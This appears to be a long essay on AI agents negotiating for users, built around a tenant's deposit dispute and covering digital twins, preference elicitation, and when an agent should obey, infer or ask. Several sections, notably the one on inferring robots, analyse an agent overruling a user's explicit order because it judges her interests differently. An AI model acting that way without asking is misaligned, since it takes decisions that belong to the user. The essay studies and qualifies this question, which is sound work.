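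The tenant's agent could make the same mistake with the reference. If it saw that she had asked her last two landlords for letters, it might correctly conclude that she values references, but miss that she has already signed for her next flat.

Interviews are bad at catching these errors because neither the agent nor the user knows which facts will matter. The man had no reason to list his sports equipment before anyone offered him a snowboard. After the offer, the agent could have asked him a much narrower question, but the experiment's rules did not allow it.

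### Predicting one person or people in general

Researchers have also given models far more information about a person than a ten-minute interview could provide. The result, called a digital twin, is meant to answer questions as that person would. Some early results were impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team built twins of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. The twins matched people's survey answers 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, and its twins averaged 71.7% accuracy.

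Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job, and compared each person's answers with the twin's. A twin lost points in proportion to the distance between the two answers. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833 out of 1.

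The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no personal information. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, so the hundreds of other answers given to the twins added almost nothing to their accuracy.

| Test | What the model knew about the person | Score | Comparison |
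|---|---|---|---|
| Project Swap, pairs of books | A five-minute chat | 61% | 50% by guessing |
| Ellis and Huang, lotteries | Written instructions | 71% | 65% with no personal information |
| Ellis and Huang, lotteries | 13 earlier choices | 74% | 65% with no personal information |
| Peng and colleagues, 19 studies | More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.734 with no personal information |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But in each test, the model gained much less from learning about the person than its raw score suggests. Personal information also seems to help more when it closely resembles the new decision, as it did with the lotteries.

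A model can score well without understanding anyone in particular. Suppose 70 out of 100 tenants would rather take a smaller payment now than wait three months. An agent that assumes this about every tenant will be right 70% of the time but wrong about all 30 who would rather wait. To check for this, Peng and colleagues tested whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It was 0.145 with demographics alone and 0.08 with no personal information, so the extra answers helped the model tell people apart, but only weakly.

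Newer work has found much the same. Wang and colleagues report that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while revealing little about which people differ from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave that average unchanged. Newer models and richer information improved some of the study's measures but did not reliably fix this problem. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted people's personality scores from their writing, but the predictions were often close to what the models would have guessed for anybody. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, though it succeeded only for some traits.

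A negotiating agent needs to know which terms its user likes and how much each is worth to her. Developers often get these figures by asking a language model to estimate what the user would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another and found that they were not. If the early payment is worth $300 to the tenant and the reference $400, she should need $100 to swap the reference for the early payment. A model asked about the swap directly might give a different amount. The agent could then accept or reject the same offer depending on how the question to the model was phrased.

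### Corrections and approval

Letting users correct the agent may help. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the UK help build agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. An AI model first wrote a description of each person from survey answers. In an interview scheduled for an hour, the participants corrected the description, tried the agent on a few scenarios and refined it where it had badly misrepresented them. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

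Fell then gave the people and their agents new scenarios separately. Some agents took the same side as their person every time and others almost never did. The agents never gave a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The people who objected worried that they might need the car in a hurry. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents talked about the benefits to the electricity grid.

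An agent can also generalize too far from a correction. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households and had this added to the agent's description. When a later scenario included such a tariff, the agent opposed the proposal, but the participant was neutral. Similarly, if the tenant rejects $1,500 because the landlord's message was rude, her agent might conclude that she will never accept less than the full amount.

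With only 12 participants, the study can't show how common these errors are, but it suggests why people might miss them. The participants had mostly seen their agents do well in scenarios where they could correct the agents. Fell argues that taking part in the design can make people trust an agent more than they should.

Some participants also changed their minds to agree with the agent. One man who disliked automatic control over his appliances read his agent's answer and concluded that he only objected to somebody else controlling them. The agent may have helped him understand himself, or it may have talked him into a new opinion. Either way, his agreement is poor evidence that the agent already understood him when it answered.

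Approval of a finished recommendation has the same weakness. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour wherever more than one was reasonable, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. They were making professional judgments, not deciding what they wanted for themselves, but a tenant is unlikely to be much more independent about an unfamiliar legal dispute. If her agent recommends $1,500 and a reference and she replies "fine", the agent has her permission, but it shouldn't treat her reply as strong evidence of her preferences when it handles her next dispute.

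### Preferences that people form as they choose

All these tests compare the agent's answer with the user's own, which assumes she already has one. Since the 1990s, researchers including Baruch Fischhoff and James Bettman have argued that people often construct their preferences while deciding. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *Beyond expert users*. They distinguish features a person can judge straight away, such as price, from those she can judge only after seeing examples and those she needs someone to explain.

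The tenant can say at once that she would like more money, but she may have to compare offers before she knows how much less she would accept to be paid sooner. She may also need somebody to explain that accepting $1,500 "in full settlement" would probably mean giving up the other $500 for good. If her agent asks her at the start about settlement wording, she won't have a useful answer.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, including neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had asked for, and in 75% after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so some may have been guesses that the person would soon have dropped.

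They also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who begin with only a few preferences and form others if the agent gives them the right kind of help. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five products and the shopper picks one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's complete preferences from the start. When the shopper had to develop them in conversation, the agent and shopper together succeeded only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested got above 56% in fashion, films or books. The agents could usually search well enough, but they taught the shoppers too little about what to look for and left important details out of their recommendations.

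Even this benchmark assumes that each shopper has one right product and never changes her mind once she has formed a preference. People do change their minds, and bargaining is one reason. In *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described how Stanford students judged two compromise plans for the university's investments in companies doing business in South Africa. The students thought less of whichever plan they believed the university was about to adopt. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value a concession less because the other side has offered it.

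Some preferences are still easy to predict. In the lottery experiment, Claude used people's earlier choices to predict others they made, and it was right 99% of the time when one option was plainly better or worth far more on average. An agent can safely assume that the tenant would rather have $2,000 today than $1,500 today. Her preferences are least settled when she has to trade one kind of thing for another, such as money for time, and these trades make integrative bargaining possible.

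Suppose she tells her agent on Monday that a reference would be worth $400 to her, and on Thursday the landlord offers to write one. She may wonder why he is so willing and decide that a letter from him is worth very little. If she were negotiating herself, she could then ask for something else. Her agent, still using Monday's figure, would count the letter as a $400 gain.

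## When should an agent obey, infer or ask?

Suppose the tenant's agent can secure either $2,000 in three months or $1,500 this week with a reference, and doesn't know which the tenant would prefer. Let p be the probability, given everything the agent has seen, that she needs both the money this week and the reference. For simplicity, assume for now that she needs either both or neither.

Obeying her demand gets her $2,000. Switching to the other deal without asking leaves her $200 better off with probability p and $500 worse off with probability 1 − p. The average gain is 200p − 500(1 − p), or 700p − 500, which is positive only when p is above about 0.71.

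Now suppose the agent can ask her first, and answering is $20 worth of trouble for her. If she needs both, she accepts the deal and gains $200. If not, she turns it down and still has the $2,000. Asking therefore gains her 200p − 20 dollars on average. This is better than obeying when p is above 0.10 and better than switching without asking when p is below 0.96.

The agent should obey if p is under 0.10, ask if it is between 0.10 and 0.96, and switch without asking only if it is above 0.96. The 0.71 threshold applies only if the agent can't reach her. At p = 0.80, switching gains her $60 on average and asking gains her $140, because asking removes a one-in-five chance of losing $500. The agents in Anthropic's book exchange put 61% of pairs in the right order. An agent that understood her about that well should clearly ask.

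Tenants with only one of the two needs lose $100 or $200, rather than $500, by switching. If a tenant who doesn't need both is equally likely to need only the cash, only the reference or neither, a wrong switch costs her about $267 on average, and the break-even probability falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

These calculations leave out her right to make the decision. A lawyer would have to ask her even at p = 0.97, because the client decides whether to settle.

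### The general rule

Let G be what the user gains if the agent is right to depart from her demand, L what she loses if it is wrong to, and c what she loses when it stops to ask her.

- Switching beats obeying when p > L / (G + L).
- Asking beats obeying when p > c / G.
- Asking beats switching when p < 1 − c / L.

If c is more than GL / (G + L), which is about $143 here, asking is never the best choice.

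Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) derives a rule for when LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email, should act, ask or do nothing. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was higher, and opened the calendar if it was higher still. The thresholds depended on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar was more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher probability before opening it. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

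Horvitz also recommended doing less when unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. The tenant's agent could similarly ask the landlord to keep his offer open until the evening, which wouldn't commit her to anything.

The table shows how the thresholds move in the deposit dispute.

| Case | Ask rather than obey above | Ask rather than switch below | If asking is impossible, switch above |
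|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| A question costs $100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| A question costs $150 | Never ask | Never ask | 0.71 |
| A wrong switch costs $2,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| A wrong switch costs $50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A correct switch gains $1,000 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The tenant who needs neither cash nor a reference may be holding out for the admission that full payment would imply. If she values that admission at $1,500, a wrong switch might cost her $2,000, which she can't recover once the agent has settled. In the $50 case, if the landlord lets her cancel until the next day, she can undo a mistake just by cancelling, provided she notices it in time.

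Holding to the demand can also have irreversible consequences. In the last row, if the tenant needs the reference, she will lose her next flat without it, so the agent should ask her even if it thinks there is only a 3% chance that she does.

Delay makes asking less valuable. If there is a 25% chance that the landlord withdraws his offer before she replies, asking gains 150p − 20 on average, and the range of p in which it is the best choice shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.87.

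### If the agent is too sure of itself

The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks but succeeded only 22% of the time.

Suppose the tenant's agent made an error of the same size, estimating p at 0.77 when it was really 0.22. If it couldn't ask, it would switch, expecting to gain her $39, and would lose her $346 on average. If it could ask, it would, and she would gain $24. On the original figures, the agent asks across such a wide range of p that many errors in its estimate don't change what it does.

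Overconfidence does more harm near the top of the range. An agent that puts p at 0.97 will switch without asking. If p is really 0.70, switching loses the tenant $10 on average, whereas asking would have gained her $120. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate predictions by telling agents to look for bugs in the work they were judging. A negotiating agent could similarly look for reasons its user might refuse a deal before deciding that she would accept it.

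### Learning from imperfect orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares obeying with inferring over a long series of orders. In its model, a person orders a robot, meaning any autonomous system, to do something at each step, and the robot decides whether to do it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which only she knows. Each action has features, such as the amount and date of a payment, and her preferences are the weights she puts on those features.

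She sometimes gives the wrong order, but she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to zero, she nearly always gives the best order, and when it is very large, her orders are almost random.

An obedient robot carries out a person's latest order. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much weight the person gives each consideration, then does whatever is best according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues proved that the best inferring robot does at least as well as the obedient one on average, and does better unless the person always gives the best order.

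An obedient agent repeats every mistake the user makes, while an agent that infers what she wants can use her other orders to recognise a mistake. Suppose the tenant has had her agent handle 50 small disputes, and in 49 of them she told it to accept a quick payment. In the other, after an argument, she tells it to hold out for three months over $30. The obedient agent holds out, but the agent that infers has good evidence that she would rather be paid now.

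In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage grew as it saw more orders. The most error-prone people eventually gained the most from the robot, but it took longer to learn what they wanted because their orders were less informative.

The tenant has given her agent only one order about her deposit, so it has little to learn from. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot will nearly always obey a first order if it infers what a person wants by choosing the weights that make their orders most probable, because some set of weights usually makes a single order correct. A robot that starts with assumptions about people in general may not obey. An agent that expects tenants to want fast cash could therefore overrule its user's first instruction.

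### When the model leaves something out

All these proofs assume that the robot is programmed with the features the person might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some out, the inferring robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the obedient one.

An agent that considers too many possible motives is safer than one that considers too few. Suppose the tenant's agent considers only the amount and date of payment. Her bank records show that she often pays fees to get money early, so the agent takes her order to hold out for $2,000 for a mistake and overrules it. The order would have made sense if the agent had also considered that she might want an admission from the landlord. In the simulations, including irrelevant features did much less harm than leaving out relevant ones. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

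Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to check whether its model was missing a feature. The robot obeyed the first ten orders unconditionally, and after each one it worked out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With a good model, it should nearly always have chosen the action the person ordered. If it often chose something else, its model was probably missing a feature, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

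Milli and colleagues advised aiming for robots that can judge when to follow an order, but making sure that today's robots err on the side of obedience. The case for inferring may be weaker than their proofs suggest, because their simulated people made random mistakes, and they acknowledge that real people err less randomly. If the tenant gets angry with every landlord, her orders will all be wrong in the same direction, and seeing more of them won't correct the error. The robot in their model also can't ask the person what she meant.

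### Which question to ask next

Researchers on automated negotiation were working on that problem before language models could bargain. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) describes an agent that questions its user while it negotiates. The agent starts with rough estimates of how much the user would value each deal and how likely the other side is to accept it. It can ask for her exact valuation of any deal, but each question carries a penalty, and it must ask about a deal before proposing or accepting it.

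The algorithm builds on "Pandora's problem", which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A person faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it, and can keep only one prize. Weitzman gave each box an index, z. If she already had a prize worth z, she would be indifferent about opening the box, because the average amount by which its contents would improve on z equals the fee. She should open the boxes in order from the highest index to the lowest, and stop when she has a prize worth more than every remaining index.

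For the tenant, the landlord's deal is a box that costs $20 to open and contains $2,200 with probability p and $1,500 otherwise. Its index z satisfies p(2,200 − z) = 20, so z = 2,200 − 20/p. She already has $2,000 available, so the question is worth asking when z is above 2,000, which happens when p is above 0.10, the same threshold as before.

The agent can also use the index to decide which question to ask first. If p is 0.5, the landlord's reference deal has an index of $2,160. He would also pay $1,900 in two weeks, a deal that is equally likely to be worth $1,900 or $2,100 to her and has an index of $2,060. The agent should ask about the reference deal first and accept it if she says it is worth $2,200. Otherwise, it should ask about the second deal.

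Uncertainty about a deal's value raises its index. In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for Alice. One offer could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her, and another between 0.4 and 0.6. Both are worth 0.5 on average, but if asking a question takes 0.2 off the value she gets, the first has an index of 0.37 and the second 0.30. The agent asks about the first offer first, because it might be excellent and Alice can refuse it if it isn't.

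Baarslag and Gerding tested the algorithm in 200 simulated negotiations, each with ten possible deals. They compared it with agents that asked about every deal, asked at random, or asked about whichever deal had the highest expected value after deducting the penalty for asking. When there was no penalty, the algorithm did as well as asking about everything. It beat all the others when the penalty per question was between 0.1 and 0.7, on a scale where the best possible deal was worth 1. Once the penalty reached about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away.

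The algorithm treats each deal's value as independent of the others, which is unrealistic for the tenant. If she rejects the first deal because she has savings, the agent should also lower its estimate of how much she values payment in two weeks.

### When an answer would change nothing

In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) allowed for questions that reveal only part of what the user wants, such as "Is this deal worth more than 0.75 to you?" Before asking, their agent works out its best sequence of offers under each possible answer. It then compares the average result with the result it expects without asking. The difference is the value of the information, and the agent asks only when that value exceeds the burden of asking.

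In their example, Alice's agent is selling spare energy to a neighbour. It has an exact value to her for one deal but only an estimated range, 0.5 to 1, for another. It can ask whether the uncertain deal is worth more than 0.75. If the known deal is worth 0.6, the agent will propose the uncertain one first whatever she says, so asking has no value. If the known deal is worth 0.7, a "no" would make the agent propose that deal first. When the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting each deal, the question is worth 0.024, so the agent should ask only if the burden of asking is smaller than that. The question would be worth less if the neighbour were less likely to accept, because there is little point in asking Alice about deals she probably can't get.

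Baarslag and Kaisers tested this agent on three standard negotiation problems, with 258 possible questions in all. It did better than agents that chose whichever question came closest to halving their uncertainty about the user. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question reduced the result by less than 6% of the best possible one. The method looks only one question ahead, because planning a whole series takes too much computation.

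The 2020 Automated Negotiation League, a contest between bargaining programs, made this problem its main challenge. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* explains that agents started with only a partial ranking of their user's preferred outcomes and incurred a penalty for obtaining more information.

### What else a representative needs

Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues argued in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017) that, besides good questions, an agent needs an accurate description of what the parties are negotiating about, the ability to deal with the same people repeatedly, and its user's trust. They proposed that the agent keep two models of the problem, a detailed one for its own calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user.

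They also pointed out that people care whether they lost face, whether the other side listened and whether the relationship will last. An agent that asks the tenant only what each deal is worth to her will probably miss these concerns, which is the problem of missing features that Milli and colleagues described.

An agent that handles a user's disputes for years can use one answer many times, which makes the question more worthwhile. But her preferences can change. If she has built up some savings since last year, her answer then about quick cash will mislead the agent, so it needs to ask again from time to time.

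### When language models ask

The experimenters gave these earlier agents their starting probabilities, but a language model usually has to estimate them itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, do this in *Value of Information*. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts her possible answers to a question, and estimates how much those answers would improve its decision. If no question would improve the decision enough to justify the burden of asking, the model acts.

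Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted for ten times as much as a correct animal, so asking questions about illness was more worthwhile. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Agents that kept asking until their confidence reached a set threshold could do about as well, but only when the researchers adjusted the threshold for each task and each penalty for asking. The method still asked too many questions when the penalty was very high. In one test it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

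A question can also reveal a lot about the user without helping her. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a choice between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about her but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when she has to arrive would help. To teach a small model the difference, they continued the same conversation with and without a given question and rewarded the model according to how much the question improved the result. The trained model had the highest average score in all ten of their tests and beat the next best method by 13.2 percentage points in travel planning.

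Telling a model to ask good questions doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous request. When prompted to seek clarification, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Agents also respond to the wrong signals. According to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), programming agents tend to ask when an instruction leaves out a specific item, such as which of several failed jobs to restart. When the user's purpose is vague, they are more likely to guess or put off the task, and the prospect of greater damage doesn't prompt them to ask, although under the rule above it should make them more willing to. "Get my full $2,000 deposit back" doesn't obviously leave anything out, so an agent with the same habits might not ask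 the tenant anything, however much she stood to lose.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. The same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs with one coding program and 10.5% with another. Models also differ in the mistakes they make when they ask. Among runs in which an agent asked something, *LHAW* (2026) found unnecessary questions in 38% for GPT-5.2 and too little clarification in 31% for Google's Gemini models. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

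Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report doubt about whether an action would succeed separately from doubt about what the user wants. The tenant's agent might be sure that it can get the landlord to pay $1,500 but unsure whether she would want it to. A single confidence score mixes the two, though only doubt about what she wants is a reason to ask her. Across five models, separate reporting raised a combined measure of how well agents spotted incomplete requests and avoided needless questions. On simulated household tasks, this measure was 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

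Users can reduce the need for questions by saying more at the start. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom asked for clarification when a user's constraints were unclear, and recommends stating in advance what the agent may access and which changes need approval. It bases this advice on the pattern of failures it observed, but did not test the advice with users. The tenant could say in advance whether the agent may mention her overdraft, but she would struggle to set limits on a reference that nobody has offered yet.

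### Tired users and leading questions

Most of these methods assign the same cost to every question, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The third interruption in an afternoon is usually more annoying than the first. Suppose answering the first question is as much trouble to the tenant as losing $20, the second $40 and the third $60. If p is 0.70 and the agent needs all three answers to learn whether she wants the deal, asking gains her only $20 on average, compared with $120 if one question settled the matter.

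Agents can often manage with fewer questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only about things that affect a programming task and that the user is likely to know. It performed about as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The users were simulated, though, so the results don't show how many questions real people would tolerate.

Questions can also be intrusive. To find out whether the tenant needs quick cash, the agent has to ask about her finances, and she may not want to discuss them with software. Dong and colleagues think users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to go ahead without an answer.

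How the agent words a question can change the user's answer. Baarslag and colleagues note that people may reverse their preferences depending on whether they see an outcome as a gain or a loss. The tenant may be more likely to agree if asked "Would you like $1,500 this week and a reference?" than if asked "Would you give up $500 to be paid sooner?" People also tend to judge a deal by what the other side gets from it. If the agent mentions that the landlord would save about $480, the tenant might refuse an offer she would otherwise have accepted.

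The calculation at the start assumed that she always answers correctly. If the question's wording leads her to answer incorrectly 10% of the time, asking gains her an average of 230p − 70 dollars more than obeying. The value of p above which asking is better than obeying then rises from 0.10 to 0.30. At p = 0.5, asking gains her $45 instead of $80.

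## When is it better to hold to the stated demand?

The landlord's offers depend partly on what he thinks the agent will accept, but the calculations about when to obey, infer or ask treat those offers as fixed. If he expects the agent to reinterpret "my full $2,000" as soon as he suggests something else, he has less reason to pay $2,000.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why holding to a demand can get a negotiator a better deal. He considered only distributive bargaining, not integrative. Any price between the two sides' reservation values is better for both than no deal, so each would give way if sure that the other wouldn't. Schelling wrote that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and a negotiator who can't give way can therefore do better than one who can.

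### The $70 limit

Suppose a buyer values a used camera at $100 and the seller would sell it for as little as $60. They have $40 to divide, and an even split gives a price of $80. Now suppose the buyer's agent can't pay more than $70, and the seller knows it. She gains $10 by selling at $70 and nothing by refusing, so she accepts, and the buyer gains $30 instead of $20.

If the seller believes that the agent will reinterpret the buyer's limit, she holds out for $80. The agent might reason that the buyer would rather pay $80 than lose a camera worth $100 to him. It would be right about his interest, but he would pay $10 more than if the seller had expected the agent to hold to his limit.

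The seller may hold out without being certain that the agent will give in. If she loses the sale when the agent refuses, she is choosing between a sure $10 and a chance of $20, so she holds out if she thinks the agent is more likely than not to give in. If she can still take the $70 afterwards, she loses nothing by holding out and even a small chance is enough, so the limit works best on an offer that expires.

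The buyer's reservation value is $100, and the tactic depends on the agent keeping that figure separate from the $70 demand. If the agent tells the seller that he would pay up to $100, she will ask for $100. If it tells her that it has authority to pay only $70, she has to treat that as the limit. Schelling gives the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The man could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he is telling the truth when he says he won't pay it.

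If a buyer has set a limit of $70, an agent trained not to lie can say that it isn't authorised to go higher, but not that the buyer would never pay more.

A limit can also block a worthwhile deal. Suppose the seller's minimum might be $80 instead of $60. Without a limit, an even split would leave the buyer $10 better off if the minimum is $80 and $20 better off if it is $60. With the $70 limit, he gains nothing in the first case and $30 in the second, so the limit raises his average gain only if $60 is the more likely minimum. The tenant has the same problem if she insists on $2,000 this week. A landlord who is merely slow to pay may find the money, but one who needs his next tenant's deposit to pay her can't do so until it arrives.

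### Making the limit believable

Economists have turned Schelling's remarks about agents into a theory of strategic delegation. John Vickers showed in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985) that someone may get better results from an agent who doesn't share her preferences. In his example, a rival is deciding whether to enter a company's market. If the rival enters, the company would make more by tolerating it than by fighting, and the rival knows this. But if the company's managers are known to enjoy fighting, the rival stays out, which is the most profitable result for the company.

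*Observable Contracts* (1991), by Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai, proves that when people act through delegates whose contracts everyone can see, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Every price from $60 to $100 meets that test in the camera sale, so visible instructions could in principle support $70, $80 or $90. Visible instructions don't by themselves favour the buyer, because the seller can write them too.

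Secret instructions are much weaker because the seller can't respond to a limit she doesn't know about. If the agent merely tells her about it, she may suspect that every buyer's agent would say the same. Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that an unobservable contract can't commit anyone when two conditions are common knowledge: an available contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent as a side effect.

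An AI agent's supplier might similarly require the user's approval for any payment above a set amount, to prevent fraud. A seller who knows about the rule has some reason to believe the agent's stated limit, even though nobody designed the rule for bargaining.

The limit must also be hard to revise. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics consider an intermediary who can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its own instructions. Because this takes time, part of the commitment survives. Schelling mentions a messenger who is too far from home to get new orders before time runs out. An AI agent can usually reach its user in seconds. This helps when the agent has questions, but it weakens the limit, because a seller who hears "I'm only authorised to pay $70" can tell the agent to ask the user for a higher one.

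Letting the seller inspect the software wouldn't necessarily help. Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before they act, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that commitments made this way are difficult when the code can't be fully inspected or someone can change it afterwards. Both problems apply to a language model. Nobody can reliably tell from its parameters how it will respond to a particular argument, and its user can usually send it a new instruction.

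A supplier's reputation might work better. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has to think about its reputation in later accidents. If a supplier's agents had never exceeded a user's limit in a million purchases, sellers would probably believe the next limit. The supplier would have to keep to each limit even when exceeding it would clearly help one user, since sellers would learn from the exceptions. Reinterpreting one buyer's limit for his own good could therefore raise the prices other buyers pay.

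### When both sides commit

The seller can also give her agent a limit. If her agent may not accept less than $90 and the buyer's agent may not pay more than $70, they make no sale. Schelling describes the same accidental deadlock between two people who bargain by post, when each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives.

The table gives the buyer's gain and then the seller's.

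| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent can't go below $90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is flexible** | $20, $20 | $10, $30 |
| **Buyer's agent can't go above $70** | $30, $10 | $0, $0 |

Each side would like to be the only one with a fixed limit. If they choose without knowing what the other has done, then in one equilibrium each sets a limit half the time. A quarter of sales then fail, and each side gains $15 on average, compared with $20 if neither sets a limit.

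In experiments with human bargainers, too, Schotter and colleagues (*Bargaining through agents*, 2000) found substantially more inefficiency when people bargained through agents than when the principals bargained themselves. They think this helps explain why face-to-face bargaining does so well in laboratories while negotiations elsewhere often break down.

AI assistants could get stuck over much smaller matters. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes two people who let their assistants choose one of three meeting times. If each assistant insists on a different time, expecting the other to yield, the meeting doesn't happen. This can happen even when the assistants can make their commitments depend on each other's code.

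*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines a remedy in which the principals agree with each other to give their representatives goals that differ from their own. The buyer and seller could agree to trade at $80 if their agents deadlock, while the agents go on bargaining as though a deadlock meant no sale. If the agents behave as before, nobody does worse, and each side gains $20 whenever the agents deadlock. But once a deadlock is harmless, both users have a reason to make their agents more stubborn. A buyer who would have paid $70 may then pay $80, so the users would have to agree on their agents' instructions as well.

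Users may also exaggerate to their own software. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses two firms whose learning agents repeatedly decide how much to produce. If one firm tells its agent that production costs less than it really does, the agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the first firm earns more. In the paper's example, if honest reports would earn each firm $100, a firm that alone understates its costs earns $112.50. When both firms respond to this incentive, each earns $72.

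These agents used simple learning rules and could not question what their users told them. An agent that infers its user's interests could, and might mistake a deliberate exaggeration for an error. The tenant may say $2,000 because she misunderstands her rights, or because she would accept $1,700 and wants the agent to start higher. In the second case, an agent that corrected the figure would undermine her strategy. The agent can ask her privately why she chose $2,000 without changing what it tells the landlord.

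### What the agent can safely reveal

Holding to a demand also lets the agent keep the reasons for it private. *The Manager as Negotiator* (Lax and Sebenius, 1986) describes a dilemma in which negotiators have to disclose some of their interests to find trades, but the other side can use that information to claim more of the gain. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains that people hold back even when both sides would benefit from openness, because the two sides share the gains from disclosure but the person who discloses bears all the risk.

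Suppose the tenant needs both quick cash and a reference, and her agent tells the landlord exactly how much each is worth to her. He then knows that $1,300 this week with a reference letter is worth $1,300 + $300 + $400 = $2,000 to her, the same as full payment in three months. If he offers slightly more than $1,300 and refuses to go higher, he takes nearly all the benefit of the trade. His original offer of $1,500 would have gained her $200.

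The agent needs to know her interests to recognise a good offer, but the landlord can make one without knowing them all. The agent can therefore keep some of them private, though it might still reveal them without stating a number. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with the sale of a used car. The owner has told her agent to hide her $12,000 minimum and not to reveal that she is keen to sell. In the paper's example of a failure, the agent reveals the minimum, accepts $11,500 under pressure and then remarks that the owner seems "pretty motivated". Even without the first two mistakes, that remark would encourage the buyer to wait for a lower price.

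*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) treats a deadline, a weak alternative and eagerness to settle as strategic weaknesses in a set of simulated negotiations. The counterparty concedes less when it learns about any of them, and a sentence disclosing the user's limit can wipe out her gain. Relevant evidence, by contrast, raises what the counterparty will pay. In the deposit dispute, the agent might sort its information as follows.

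| Information | Tell the landlord before terms are settled? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
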